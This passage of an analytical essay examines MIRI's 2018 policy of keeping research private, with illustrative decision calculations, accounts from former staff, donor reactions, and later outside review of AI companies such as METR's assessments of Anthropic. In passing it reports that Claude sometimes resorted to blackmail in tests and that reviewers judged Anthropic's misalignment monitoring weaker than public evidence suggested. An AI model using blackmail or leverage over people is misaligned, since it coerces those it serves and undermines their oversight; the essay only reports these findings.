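David Manheim, who later wrote with Rice about the arguments for MIRI's research, recognised the problem from biosecurity. People in that field avoid publicly discussing how to prevent the attacks they worry about, since a bad actor might take an interest. He commented that having "walls between what you think about and what you discuss" has a real downside. This agrees with MIRI's view of the problem, but it less clearly supports MIRI's solution. A secrecy rule may let researchers think without worrying about what they can share, but it also restricted what MIRI's staff could discuss with outsiders in their daily work.

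Soares also argued that the rule saves work even if every fear about publishing turns out to be unfounded. A nervous researcher can mention an idea to a colleague at once and leave checking whether it is dangerous until somebody wants to publish it. Most ideas fail for ordinary reasons before then and never need checking. This seems right, but a milder rule would save the same work. MIRI could have kept ideas private until somebody had checked them, then published all the harmless ones without requiring a particular benefit to safety.

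### A worked decision

MIRI gave no figures for any of this. The following numbers are only an illustration, and none of them are MIRI's.

Suppose that publishing a result at once brings a benefit of 1, but that if the result also speeds up dangerous research, the harm costs 40. Waiting a few years reduces the benefit to 0.7, because others have less time to build on the result. But by then MIRI can recognise three out of four harmful results, and it never releases those. If *p* is the chance that a result is harmful, the expected values are

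Publish now: 1 − 40*p*

Wait: 0.7 × (1 − 0.75*p*) − 40 × 0.25*p*

In the second line, the 0.7 applies only to results that MIRI eventually releases, and the harm comes only from the quarter of harmful results that MIRI fails to recognise as harmful. Keeping every result private permanently would have a value of 0.

| Chance of harm | Publish now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| 1% | 0.60 | 0.59 |
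| 5% | −1.00 | 0.17 |
| 10% | −3.00 | −0.35 |

The right policy depends on the chance of harm. MIRI should publish at once if that chance is below about 1%, wait if it is between 1% and roughly 6.7%, and never publish if it is higher. A difference of a few percentage points can therefore change the policy from publishing at once to never publishing, and nobody can estimate the danger of a new concept that precisely. Soares himself said it was very difficult to predict which ideas a given insight might unlock.

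If MIRI could recognise only one harmful result in four, the threshold between publishing and waiting would rise from 1% to about 3%. If the harm were 400 instead of 40, the threshold would fall to about 0.1%. Someone who thinks a capabilities insight could help cause human extinction will therefore favour waiting at almost any probability, as long as waiting helps identify the dangerous results.

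The example leaves out the chance that somebody else will make the same discovery, in which case MIRI's silence only delays the harm. It also assumes that publishing later would still bring the benefit, but most of that benefit will be lost if AGI arrives first.

### The costs MIRI conceded

MIRI expected the policy to have substantial costs and listed them:

- It would be harder to attract researchers and judge their ability, because MIRI would have fewer chances to try working with them.
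- Researchers elsewhere would not benefit from MIRI's insights as they emerged.
- Visitors and remote scholars would see less of the work and so give less useful feedback.
- Donors would find it harder to tell whether the research deserved support.
- Keeping secrets would itself take effort and cause social difficulties.

MIRI planned to work hard on the recruitment problem and was not very worried about failing to speed up other researchers. It expected the other drawbacks of nondisclosure to apply in full. Soares also regretted that MIRI could collaborate less with the few outsiders pursuing deconfusion, and invited them to get in touch or apply for a job. He acknowledged that the longer MIRI kept a result private, the more likely someone was to waste time rediscovering it.

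These drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting such a policy years earlier. By 2018 it had more money, and outreach seemed less like its particular strength than it had before January 2015, when a conference in Puerto Rico brought AI researchers together with people worried about long-term risk. MIRI now expected the policy to speed up its research significantly on balance, but the outcome of its private research by 2020 gave little sign that it had. MIRI also later dropped the view that outreach was a job for others, and in January 2024 it made policy and communications its main focus.

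It is hard to judge how much useful criticism MIRI gave up, because publishing a paper doesn't guarantee that anyone will check it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its central claim. The sample is small, and Navaie classified the papers alone. But the reviewer who greatly impressed Open Philanthropy in 2017 could assess logical induction only because MIRI had written it up.

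### First reactions

Press coverage focused more on the secrecy than on the theory behind it. The Axios article *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* called the policy "the most extreme reaction we've seen yet" to the question of how open researchers should be about potentially dangerous work. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that an AI research organisation taking this step was useful, if only because it "generates data for the community" about the consequences.

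Clark's hope was reasonable, but a secret programme produces poor data. Outsiders may not hear about its success, and they cannot tell whether a failed programme would have done better in the open.

Ben Pace, who helped run LessWrong, defended the policy in a comment on Bensinger's post. He quoted the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who worked in isolation from 1945 to 1948 and believed that the ability to be alone had mattered more than quickness of mind. Pace concluded that MIRI's decision was "quite sensible" for an organisation devoted entirely to research progress, but he called being closed by default "a very bad strategy" for outreach and for building a field of alignment research. Grothendieck went on to publish thousands of pages, so his example supports working alone more than keeping results private.

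Other commenters considered people who might have used the research. Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, was planning a dissertation on corrigibility and on agents with limited effects on the world. He said it would be frustrating to spend it duplicating what MIRI already knew about some new kind of optimization, though he understood the policy and thought it might do good.

Donald Hobson pointed out that MIRI had overlooked future trainees. He thought AGI was probably far enough away that many of the people who would make the breakthroughs were not yet researchers. A bright student who might join MIRI in five years would be reading its existing work, and would arrive having thought along the right lines for years. Hobson suggested that MIRI post its rough notes once it was confident they were safe, since dedicated readers would work through even fragments. This answers Soares's point about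 half-formed ideas quite well, because although most scientists would ignore the notes, MIRI needed only a few unusual readers, the people it most wanted to hire.

### How other groups drew the line

In a charter published earlier in 2018, OpenAI said that it still published most of its AI research, but expected safety and security concerns to reduce this in future and sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. OpenAI thus planned to withhold work on capabilities and share work on safety. MIRI was withholding even safety research, because it did not trust anyone, including its own staff, to distinguish safety work from capabilities work early enough.

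MIRI's example gave other researchers no rule to follow. In September 2020, Kosoy asked in *Needed* for shared guidelines on which alignment results to publish and what to do with the rest. She thought it unreasonable to expect every researcher to answer these questions alone. MIRI counted her research among its most interesting public work of that year.

Conjecture, an alignment company in London, published a much more detailed policy in 2022. It covered only "infohazards", by which Conjecture meant information that could bring AGI closer. Even the fact that Conjecture was interested in a published technique could count, because outsiders who learned of it might pay more attention to the technique. Staff had to classify each project as secret, private or public. Each secret project had a written list of everyone who knew about it. Members of a private project could share it with named groups.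 Any new project that might conceivably advance capabilities was to start as secret.

Conjecture could make a project public only if every member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agreed. It was considering Yudkowsky, Christiano and Hubinger as outsiders but had not settled the list. An "infohazard coordinator" kept track of all the projects, and the whole company was to review the policy every quarter. MIRI had not described a procedure like this in 2018.

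Conjecture divided up information even among its own employees. It calculated that if each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that they all do is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. At 99% each it is 74%, and at 90% each it is 4%. MIRI's closed rooms have the same problem, because adding people who can talk freely is likely to make the conversation more useful but also makes a leak more likely. Conjecture also warned that secrecy could strain employees emotionally, and that stressed or isolated employees were more likely to break it.

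In 2023, Soares applied his reasoning to interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained neural networks. He supported the research and thought closing down open work on capabilities was more important. But people who understand how a network works may also see how to improve it, so he urged researchers to keep their work private if they came close to insights that would significantly advance capabilities. He guessed that they were not close yet and that secrecy would stop the field from growing, so interpretability could stay open for the time being.

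This is the reverse of MIRI's policy in 2018. MIRI had kept its early results private and planned to release them once they were mature, whereas Soares now thought an immature field should normally publish and adopt secrecy when its work became powerful. The difference may have been partly practical, because many people could contribute to interpretability in small steps, while he had expected deconfusion to come from small groups. He also hoped that researchers in different organisations would form a network, promise not to use their findings to advance capabilities, and share them freely with each other.

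### Publication and secrecy in 2025 and 2026

AI companies now keep much of their safety research private, and their reasons often differ from MIRI's. *On closed door AI safety research* draws on conversations with current and former employees. Two Anthropic researchers said the company mostly lets its staff publish safety work, though teams weigh the value of a paper against the effort of writing it. One recalled a policy of publishing such research even when it hurt the company commercially. A former policy researcher at OpenAI described a growing number of hurdles to publishing, and said papers that raised a problem without a solution were much harder to publish. Another former employee recalled that OpenAI's Superalignment team, since disbanded, had mostly been free to publish.

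According to the essay, lack of time and minor results probably explain most of the unpublished work. But a company might also hold back safety research to protect its reputation or keep an advantage over competitors. One commenter noted that news articles vilified Claude after Anthropic reported that the model sometimes resorted to blackmail in tests. If openness brings bad publicity, other companies have less reason to try it. The essay also warns that safety teams may be duplicating one another's work, as Turner had feared in 2018.

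Google DeepMind restricted publication explicitly to protect its competitive position. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), a summary of a Financial Times report, describes a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals before publication. Outsiders would find it hard to distinguish such a rule from one meant to prevent harm, because in both cases they see only that a paper has not appeared.

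Companies also restrict access to finished models. OpenAI hesitated to release its language model GPT-2 in 2019. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, called this worry misplaced in retrospect but valued the episode because it led OpenAI to release its systems gradually and learn from their use. Yet in the same month, CSET's *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal* (2026) drew attention to a TIME article about companies limiting access to their most capable models, including Claude Mythos, because of dangers in cybersecurity and biology. These decisions are easier than MIRI's in one respect, because testers can check whether a model is able to break into a computer but have no such test for a new concept.

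Navaie proposes a formal procedure for withholding research. Researchers would choose among four levels of disclosure: full publication, publication with sensitive details removed, access for approved outsiders, and delayed release. To restrict anything, they would need approval from a committee that included an independent safety reviewer. The committee would have to explain who could misuse the work and how, estimate the harm, consider milder restrictions, and set a date or condition for reconsidering. Its members would sign a public record of the decision, and anyone could challenge the decision before a second committee.

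This scheme requires the people who want secrecy to justify it, whereas MIRI required justification from those who wanted to publish. A public record would have let outsiders see how much MIRI was withholding and when it planned to reconsider. But MIRI would have struggled to complete the committee's form, because it feared uses of its ideas that nobody had thought of yet and so could not have said who might misuse them or how. Writing such a justification for every idea would also have led researchers back to weighing the dangers of each thought as they had it, which was the habit MIRI wanted to break.

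## How researchers worked under the disclosure policy

In MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), Soares defended secrecy partly by arguing that researchers think more freely when they don't expect to publish. A handful of people who worked under the policy have publicly described the secrecy, some while at MIRI and some after leaving, and their accounts can help test his claim.

### Taylor and the rule against asking

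In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, recalled that many of her colleagues had secret projects that she learned almost nothing about. She left more than a year before MIRI announced its policy, so her account covers only the early months of the private research that began in 2017.

According to Taylor, researchers were told not even to ask each other what they were working on, because someone with a secret project might then have to reveal that it existed. Instead, they were supposed to describe their projects to an executive, who could put people with similar projects in touch.

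The caution extended to general discussion of AI. Taylor wanted to write a blog post estimating when people would develop advanced AI, but was told that a serious public conversation about this would make AI arrive sooner. She later published similar forecasting work and invited readers to judge for themselves how dangerous it was. MIRI had published a rough estimate in April 2017, so the topic alone is unlikely to have been the problem.

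One commenter replied that such rules are routine in classified government work. People with a security clearance may discuss a secret only with someone who needs to know it, and sometimes can't admit that a project exists, even to others in their own small group. The commenter did not know how MIRI applied its rules, but thought they sounded reasonable if the information needed protection.

The comparison shows that people can work this way, but the managers of a weapons programme can divide up a design because they know roughly what its parts are. MIRI's researchers were still trying to find out what the parts of their problem were, so it was much harder to say in advance who needed to know what.

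Taylor accepted that coworkers might reasonably keep some things from each other, including the existence of a particular project. But the rule against asking hid only who had recently started secret work. Nobody could learn much about AI by noticing which researchers had stopped discussing their work at the same time, and a spy would learn more from published papers. She thought MIRI could have let people say they had a secret project without saying which one.

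She called the rule "strictly dominated" by this alternative. That is slightly overstated, because the rule did hide who was keeping secrets. If only some people decline to answer, their colleagues learn who they are and may guess the topic from their skills. But this benefit seems small compared with the rule's considerable drawbacks. MIRI had about eleven researchers at the end of 2017, or about 55 possible pairs, and the executive had to understand everyone's work well enough to see which pairs should talk. Two people stuck on the same confusion might never have found out, especially in a field that lacked words for its problems.

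Another commenter had the impression that many researchers liked the secrecy because saying nothing was easier than keeping track of what they were allowed to say, even though they could have said more without breaking any rule. Taylor answered that the rule was compulsory. Both may be right, since researchers could have liked a rule they had to follow.

MIRI staff disputed Taylor's recollections, particularly after she published a second post. Soares wrote that many of her claims seemed "rooted in truth, but weirdly distorted". He replied only to passages that cited him, and was not sure he had identified the conversations she meant. Another employee, who had a non-technical job and whose time at MIRI had not overlapped with hers, complained that she mixed what she had observed with what she had inferred.

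Taylor replied that nobody remembers events from years ago perfectly, and that she could report only what people had said and the most natural reading of it. She distinctly remembered hearing about the policy (apparently this one) at a meeting and arguing against it, but acknowledged that not everyone remembered it. Some people at the meeting may have understood it as a rule and others as a suggestion, and a written policy would have prevented the disagreement.

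### The looser policy of 2019

Two years later, a post by Evan Hubinger prompted Soares to describe a much less strict approach. Hubinger joined MIRI in late 2019 after an internship with Paul Christiano at OpenAI. In *What I'll be doing at MIRI*, he explained that he would keep publishing his own work by default, the reverse of MIRI's default. He believed that making AGI safe would take a whole field, and he expected to keep working with researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and several other groups. He would check his results for possible harm and try to publish anything that did not seem to pose a meaningful risk.

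Soares commented under the post that work should be public if all its researchers think it obviously should be, according to MIRI's *December 2019 newsletter* (2019). He added that the policy existed "to enable researchers" and not to annoy them. It spared them from deciding too early whether to publish, but did not overrule them once they had thought it through. He predicted that researchers who felt at all uneasy about publishing would find the policy very helpful. He also wanted keeping a result private to feel socially rewarding, not just to be formally allowed.

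Soares's comment was looser than the 2018 wording, because researchers could release work without needing a particular safety benefit to justify it, as long as they all agreed. One uneasy member could therefore keep a project private. Hubinger had also discussed his exception with MIRI beforehand, which he probably would not have needed to do if everyone already understood the policy as Soares did.

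Another researcher, whom MIRI funded, wrote that the policy had no direct effect on their work. They published the vast majority of it, and most of the rest was undeveloped early ideas. They used their own judgement about what to publish both before and after MIRI announced the policy, and didn't pursue lines of research that seemed likely to increase risk.

That is close to the self-censorship Soares had warned about. This researcher still produced publishable work, but the case doesn't refute Soares, because nobody knows what they would have found in the lines of research they avoided.

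A member of the LessWrong team replied to Hubinger with advice they had recently given a friend looking for a job in alignment, which was not to accept secrets lightly. They warned that people who know the wrong secret can't give the true reasons for their beliefs, and may find it too much effort to talk to outsiders at all, because they might let something slip. The team member cited MIRI as an example.

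### Shlegeris on outside critics

Buck Shlegeris, who did secret research himself, defended the policy. He split his time at MIRI about equally between technical work and recruitment or outreach. In November 2019 he took questions from the public in *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA* ("ask me anything"), speaking for himself, not for MIRI.

Someone asked whether MIRI's research would suffer from a lack of outside criticism. Shlegeris worried very little about losing critics who would not have engaged deeply with the work, and more about losing the few outsiders who would have. Christiano, for example, had made significant contributions to MIRI's research, and MIRI now had less access to his ideas.

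Shlegeris also doubted that more public debate would change MIRI's plans. MIRI rarely changed its strategy after talking to people with very different views, even well-informed ones, though individual researchers, including him, often changed their minds. Alignment researchers lacked the long experience that has taught physicists which kinds of argument go wrong. He thought people with different intuitions might do better to work separately until some of them made progress that persuaded the others.

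He acknowledged that engaging less with critics probably made MIRI more likely to be "barking completely up the wrong tree", but he thought the risk was worth taking.

MIRI's failure to change course after such conversations is an odd reason to have fewer of them. The critics may have had nothing useful to say, but MIRI may also have been bad at learning from them, and Shlegeris acknowledged that MIRI might be too confused. His own changes of mind suggest that the conversations had some value. His plan also works only if the separate groups eventually share their findings with each other.

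Secrecy made it harder for researchers across the field to discuss their work. Shlegeris described a conversation with a safety researcher at another organisation in which neither could tell the other some of what they had learned at work. One of them compared the pair to people sliding side by side on ice who push off from each other and can no longer change direction.

By 2019, MIRI seems to have had fewer internal restrictions on sharing information. Engineers made many of their own decisions about what to work on, so Shlegeris thought they needed a good understanding of everything the team was doing. That would be hard to get under the rule against asking that Taylor remembered. The rule may have lapsed by then, or may never have applied to people on the same project.

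MIRI had expected secrecy to make recruitment harder. In November 2018, Shlegeris predicted that MIRI would hire about ten engineers over the next year, but it hired about five. He gave other reasons for the shortfall: the work required more skill than he had thought, MIRI could not manage many people, and it now preferred to try candidates out before offering permanent jobs. But as a recruiter, he could not easily tell whether secrecy had put people off, because he would not have met those who never applied.

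### Kwa's team in 2022 and 2023

Thomas Kwa worked on alignment at MIRI in 2022 and 2023, in a small team led by Vivek Hebbar and advised by Soares. By then MIRI had given up on the 2017 programme as its main effort, but it still worried about leaks. Kwa's team was more afraid of spreading a way of thinking than any particular result. Its members believed that Soares and Yudkowsky had a mindset useful for both alignment and capabilities research. They feared that if they discussed their work with other alignment researchers, the mindset might spread through the field and reach OpenAI. In 2023, Kwa thought they had had too little evidence for this and "should have shared more".

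When a reader called the belief extraordinary, Kwa answered with some numbers, which he said were very rough. He gave a 15% chance that the mindset was useful in the first place. If it was, he thought it had a 15% chance of spreading if the team was careful, and 50% if its members talked to many people without publishing. The chance of harm was therefore

Careful: 0.15 × 0.15 ≈ 2%

Talking widely: 0.15 × 0.50 = 7.5%

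Earlier, he would have put the chance that the mindset was useful at 45%, which makes the two results about 7% and 22.5%.

Secrecy reduces the risk of speeding up capabilities but doesn't remove it. On Kwa's later numbers, being careful lowers the risk by about five percentage points, and the team should have weighed this reduction against what it lost by keeping quiet. On his earlier numbers, the reduction is about 16 points, which made the case for secrecy three times as strong. Kwa's team also worried that it was too inexperienced to have much chance of major success. If so, even a modest risk could have made the project harmful on balance.

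Kwa said the team spent far too much time discussing how to estimate these chances. MIRI had hoped that secrecy would spare researchers this kind of work. Kwa thought his ideas were much better than a year earlier, but he could not tell how much of the improvement came from Soares's way of thinking.

Soares and the team also understood the rules differently. Kwa first wrote that anyone who worked with Soares had to agree not to share his ideas. He then added that Soares had demanded this only in a couple of cases, though in practice the team wanted his advice. Soares said that he had made the agreement with Hebbar, and that on confidentiality the others answered to Hebbar and his judgement, not to Soares. He said he had tried to explain this to the whole team, perhaps without success. He also denied being confident that his ideas would work, since most ideas fail. He thought only that some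 of them might speed up capabilities research if he tried.

Another commenter had heard a few people say that MIRI's confidentiality rules had harmed them, and that some found the rules fairly paralysing. The commenter still thought the arrangement was fair, because anyone who disliked the terms could choose not to work closely with Soares or Yudkowsky. This is a good argument when people know the terms, but at least some of Hebbar's team apparently did not.

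### What MIRI published from late 2018 to 2020

MIRI continued to publish some of its research under the policy. The main public works of these years included:

- *Embedded Agency*, which Demski and Garrabrant began publishing in late 2018 and expanded in 2020, clarified how several of MIRI's older problems arise because a reasoner is part of the world it reasons about.
- *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) separated the goal that programmers train a system on from the goal the system ends up pursuing.
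- *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by Garrabrant and Ramana Kumar of DeepMind, identified a choice that alignment researchers often make without discussing it, which is whether a safe AI needs a model of people. They argued for giving priority to approaches that work without one.
- Cartesian frames, a theory by Garrabrant from 2020, clarified what it means to draw a line between an agent and its environment.
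- Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed in 2020, clarified how to reason when none of one's hypotheses is true.

MIRI (2020) considered the last two its most interesting public work of that year. In the usual model of an agent, observations come in, actions go out, and the boundary between agent and environment is fixed. Garrabrant instead made the boundary depend on how one chooses to divide the situation. A Cartesian frame lists what the agent might do, what the environment might do, and which possible world results from each combination.

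Suppose two committee members each vote yes or no. In one frame, the agent is the whole committee, which has four options. In another, the agent is the first member, who has two options, and the second member's vote is part of the environment. Both frames describe the same four possible worlds, so a theorist can compare them and say precisely in what sense the member is a smaller agent within the committee.

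Infra-Bayesianism addresses a problem for Emmy, the character in *Embedded Agency* who cannot fit a full description of her world in her head. Suppose she watches a long sequence of digits in which every second digit is 0 and the others come from a process too complicated for her to model. In ordinary Bayesian reasoning, each hypothesis must assign probabilities to all the digits, so every hypothesis she can hold is wrong.

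Kosoy and Appel let a hypothesis specify only part of the sequence. Emmy can assume that every second digit is 0 and allow any probabilities for the rest. She chooses the action with the best expected result in the worst case that her hypothesis allows. She will bet on the zeros but not on the other digits, because in the worst case she would lose those bets. MIRI valued the theory because it seemed relevant to many problems, including decision theory and embedded agency.

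MIRI called its public work unrepresentative, so these publications are poor evidence of the quality of its private work. They are also poor evidence of the effects of secrecy, because MIRI did not say which ideas, if any, began in private, so outsiders can't compare those with ideas that their authors always meant to publish.

### Whether privacy freed thought

Soares claimed that privacy freed researchers to think, while most of the complaints were about talking, so both may be justified. A researcher could think more boldly in private and then find it exhausting to work out what to say elsewhere. But the evidence that the policy hindered conversation is better than the evidence that it helped thinking. Taylor, Shlegeris and Kwa all described useful conversations that secrecy had prevented or made harder. The evidence that it helped thinking comes mainly from Soares, who was defending the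 policy and reporting what MIRI's researchers had told him. None of the others mentioned an idea they owed to privacy, although someone who had such an idea might not have been free to say so.

Kwa's experience suggests one reason the benefit may have been smaller than MIRI hoped. Under a rule of silence, researchers know not to publish, but they still have to consider how dangerous an idea is each time they decide whether to ask a friend at another organisation for help.

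These few people chose to write about their experience, and they worked under different arrangements in 2017, 2019 and 2022–2023. People content with the secrecy had little reason to post about it, and those still working at MIRI had reasons to be tactful. These accounts therefore can't show how common either experience was, or whether MIRI's researchers would have had better ideas if they had worked openly.

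## How donors judged research they could not read

MIRI's donors had even less evidence for judging its research than its former staff did. Funders can normally check research by what its results make possible or by having an expert read the papers. MIRI admitted that deconfusion gave donors few results to examine, and under its disclosure policy it would withhold most of the papers.

MIRI asked donors to fund work that outsiders could neither read nor try out. Either problem is manageable alone. Pure mathematicians rarely produce anything a donor can use, but other mathematicians can read their proofs. Investors who never saw a company's secret plans still find out whether its product works, because the company eventually has to sell it.

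Its silence would tell them very little. Suppose a donor gives a research group a 30% chance of making real progress this year. (All the percentages here are invented.) If the group is open, and would publish something in 80% of the cases where it succeeded and never where it failed, then a year without results should lower the donor's estimate to

0.3 × 0.2 / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 8%.

If the group is secretive and would publish in only 10% of the successful cases, the same silence lowers the estimate to

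0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7) ≈ 28%.

Donors cannot fairly count a year with little published research against a group that keeps its work secret. But they learn almost nothing from such a year and can expect to learn as little from the next.

### Larks's decision in 2018

A donor who writes under the name Larks faced this problem within weeks of MIRI's announcement. Larks had given to MIRI for many years, and in December 2018 published a third annual review of AI safety organisations, comparing each group's output for the year with its budget. This method made MIRI nearly impossible to review. It had published almost nothing in 2018 beyond a few pieces such as *Embedded Agency* and the rocket dialogue, and it expected to spend about $4.8 million in 2019.

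Larks had once been a summer fellow at MIRI, had friends on its staff, and thought that openness about how to build AGI was a bad idea. Larks also knew of something that MIRI had decided in 2010 not to publish, had apparently never released, and had perhaps forgotten. But the scope of the new policy surprised Larks, who had understood a year earlier that MIRI would do secret research in addition to its existing programmes, not that nearly all of them would become secret.

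There was a good argument for donating anyway. If donors pay only for what they can read, researchers have a financial reason to publish things that may be dangerous, or to avoid risky subjects. And if some of the research needed to make AI safe has to be secret, somebody must do it, and Larks could not name anyone much better suited than MIRI.

However, anyone can claim that their work is vital and must stay secret, and donors who accept the claim will sooner or later pay people who are taking advantage of them. Larks wrote that a group might also publish nothing because it had failed to produce anything publishable, because its members enjoyed believing that they had exciting secrets, or because they were doing something bad and did not want to get caught. Larks did not accuse MIRI of any of these, but a donor would see the same lack of publications in every case.

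Self-deception is the most troubling possibility because it requires no dishonesty. It is the kind of unnoticed confusion that MIRI hoped to clear up, and a closed group has fewer people to point it out.

Larks also worried that by hiding its best work, MIRI would make the field look unproductive to people who might otherwise join it. One commenter found it funny that Larks feared both that MIRI had no good research and that it was hiding some, but a donor who can't read the research may reasonably worry that it isn't good and also that, if it is, nobody will get to use it.

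Larks considered several ways for donors to deal with research they could not read. One was to fund secret research by people who follow strict moral rules regardless of the consequences, as long as the donors understood and trusted those rules. The reasoning is presumably that someone who judges actions only by their results might mislead donors if the fate of the world seemed to depend on it. Larks did not think MIRI's staff were strict rule-followers of this kind, but thought the same of most other organisations.

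Major donors could also be allowed to read the private work and vouch for it to everyone else. Larks remarked that if MIRI was already doing this, it was keeping the arrangement secret. Donors could perhaps rely on employees to leak evidence of wrongdoing but not dangerous ideas. Leaks would do little to reveal honest failure, though, since employees who sincerely believe in a project would see nothing to expose.

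Larks wrote the final decision in rot13, a cipher that shifts each letter thirteen places, so that readers could make up their own minds before decoding it. Larks praised MIRI's work as groundbreaking and hard to replace, but could not "in good faith" donate that year "given their lack of disclosure". Larks also cited MIRI's large budget and reserves. Larks planned to give instead to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, for the impressive quality and volume of its work, and to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which had produced a lot on a small budget. The decision followed the incentive Larks had worried about, because it favored groups whose work donors could read.

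Larks also planned to start paying individual researchers after the fact for work that had proved useful. Donors could in principle fund secret research the same way, by promising a reward if the group released something valuable. They would then never have to judge work they could not see. But the group would still need money for salaries in the meantime, and a reward for releasing results would encourage it to release them too early.

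### The 2019 review and the case for donating anyway

A year later Larks declined to donate for the same reason, adding that history has many examples of talented, reclusive teams who spent years on pointless work. Larks called MIRI's public paper *Risks from Learned Optimization* excellent, but it did not indicate the quality of the private work.

Academic philosophers had criticised MIRI's decision theory. Larks thought these criticisms were mostly mistaken but convincingly showed that MIRI's researchers misunderstood some of the academic work they were attacking. Larks suspected that secrecy had worsened MIRI's isolation from academia. MIRI suggested mentioning that *The Journal of Philosophy*, a leading journal, had recently accepted a MIRI paper on decision theory.

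One commenter still endorsed donating. This person found most of MIRI's papers confusing and had never relied on outside experts to check them, but had read a good deal of MIRI's broader reasoning about AI and found it coherent and sensible. *Embedded Agency* then clarified the purpose of the technical research. The commenter thought secrecy had not reduced scrutiny much, because few people had examined MIRI's work even when it was open. Paul Christiano and Wei Dai, another outside researcher, had engaged with it, but had basically said they didn't see why it would succeed, and were unlikely to prove that it would fail.

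The commenter also thought MIRI's past conduct made Larks's other explanations unlikely. MIRI had been just as cautious when it did have a result, spending almost six months deciding whether to release logical induction. Soares had reported in the 2018 update that he had solved the original version of the tiling agents problem, though he had not yet published the solution.

This is a reasonable defence of MIRI's honesty but a weaker defence of its research, because a donor can agree with MIRI about which problem to work on without knowing whether MIRI is making progress. The commenter wanted MIRI to write up at least a few clear results over the next few years. Another commenter noted that outside review had made a difference before, when Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a large grant after the logical induction paper.

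The two sides also disagreed about MIRI's reports on itself. MIRI had told supporters that its progress in 2019 was slower than expected. Larks gave this little weight, arguing that differences between such reports mostly reflect each organisation's optimism or eagerness to sell itself. The commenter replied that a somewhat negative report did not look like salesmanship. The commenter was right to take the report seriously. In December 2020, MIRI announced that the 2017 programme had "largely failed", which nobody outside could have found out independently. MIRI did tell the donors who trusted it the truth, but only after spending about $17 million in three years on all its work, public and private.

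### The money

MIRI opened its winter fundraiser on 26 November 2018, four days after publishing the new policy. By the end, according to MIRI (2018), 345 donors had given $946,981, which passed the first target of $500,000 but not the second of $1.2 million. The previous winter, 358 donors had given about $2.5 million.

Nearly the same number of people gave in both years, so secrecy does not seem to have put off donors in general. But the average gift fell from about $7,000 to about $2,700. Some large donors may have reasoned as Larks did, but the totals can't show this, because cryptocurrency prices had also collapsed during 2018 and MIRI already had enough in reserve to cover about a year and a half of expenses.

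MIRI was able to increase its spending from $3.75 million in 2018 (slightly more than it had estimated that winter) to $6 million in 2019 and a little over $7.4 million in 2020, when it had the extra expense of relocating staff during the pandemic. In 2020 Open Philanthropy gave $4.38 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $903,000, and all other contributors together gave about $1.1 million. The two institutions provided more than four-fifths of the money. MIRI held no formal fundraiser that winter because it had already received strong support and wanted its plans to be more settled before it made its case to donors.

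By then, MIRI depended mainly on a few large funders and hardly needed to persuade people in Larks's position. This would resemble the arrangement with inside donors that Larks had imagined if the funders had seen the private research, but a large grant is not evidence that they had. An expert had reviewed logical induction for Open Philanthropy, but experts could review private work only if MIRI let them read it. Even if Open Philanthropy had read everything and approved, other donors would still have had to take its word.

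### Trusted readers

Larks's idea of an insider who reads the secret work and vouches for it has since been tried in another setting. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reads confidential material at Anthropic and publishes its opinion of the risks. METR assesses danger, not whether research deserves a donation, but the public depends on it much as small donors would have depended on a reader at MIRI.

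Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They tended to agree with Anthropic that the risk was low, but examples that outsiders could not see led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it, but it removed nothing. The reviewers made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but did not change their conclusions.

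The arrangement worked less well two weeks later. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", which was also one of MIRI's reasons for secrecy. METR could still publish its main conclusions, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it. Readers of the assessment therefore cannot judge whether another expert would have reached the same conclusions.

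Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a closer arrangement. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It has therefore given six METR researchers roughly the same access as its own risk team, along with company laptops and office space. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish and may demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

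Terms like these would have suited MIRI's donors well, because a single reviewer could have told them whether the private research was real and whether it needed to be private, without revealing any of it. MIRI would have had to share its secrets with one more person, which seems a small thing to ask of an organisation spending several million dollars a year of other people's money.

Finding the reviewer would have been harder. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to be a meaningful check on it, and has only the authority Anthropic chooses to give it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those people. SE Gyges compares this with the rules for accountants, who normally could not audit someone they had dated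 or lived with.

Few people in 2018 could have judged MIRI's research and also met that standard. Larks had friends at MIRI and had once held a fellowship there, and so might not have met it. Someone outside the field would have been more independent, but would probably have needed MIRI's help to understand the work and so might have repeated MIRI's opinion of it.

Even good judges with full access often disagree. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals from one to five. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the proposals, mostly in answer to questions derived from real ones. Four researchers gave their scores separately, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised the scores. Baig and colleagues then estimated how often other researchers would agree about which of two proposals was better:

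| Judgements counted | Estimated agreement |
|---|---|
| Before discussion | 53% |
| After discussion, if the researcher felt strongly confident | 68% |
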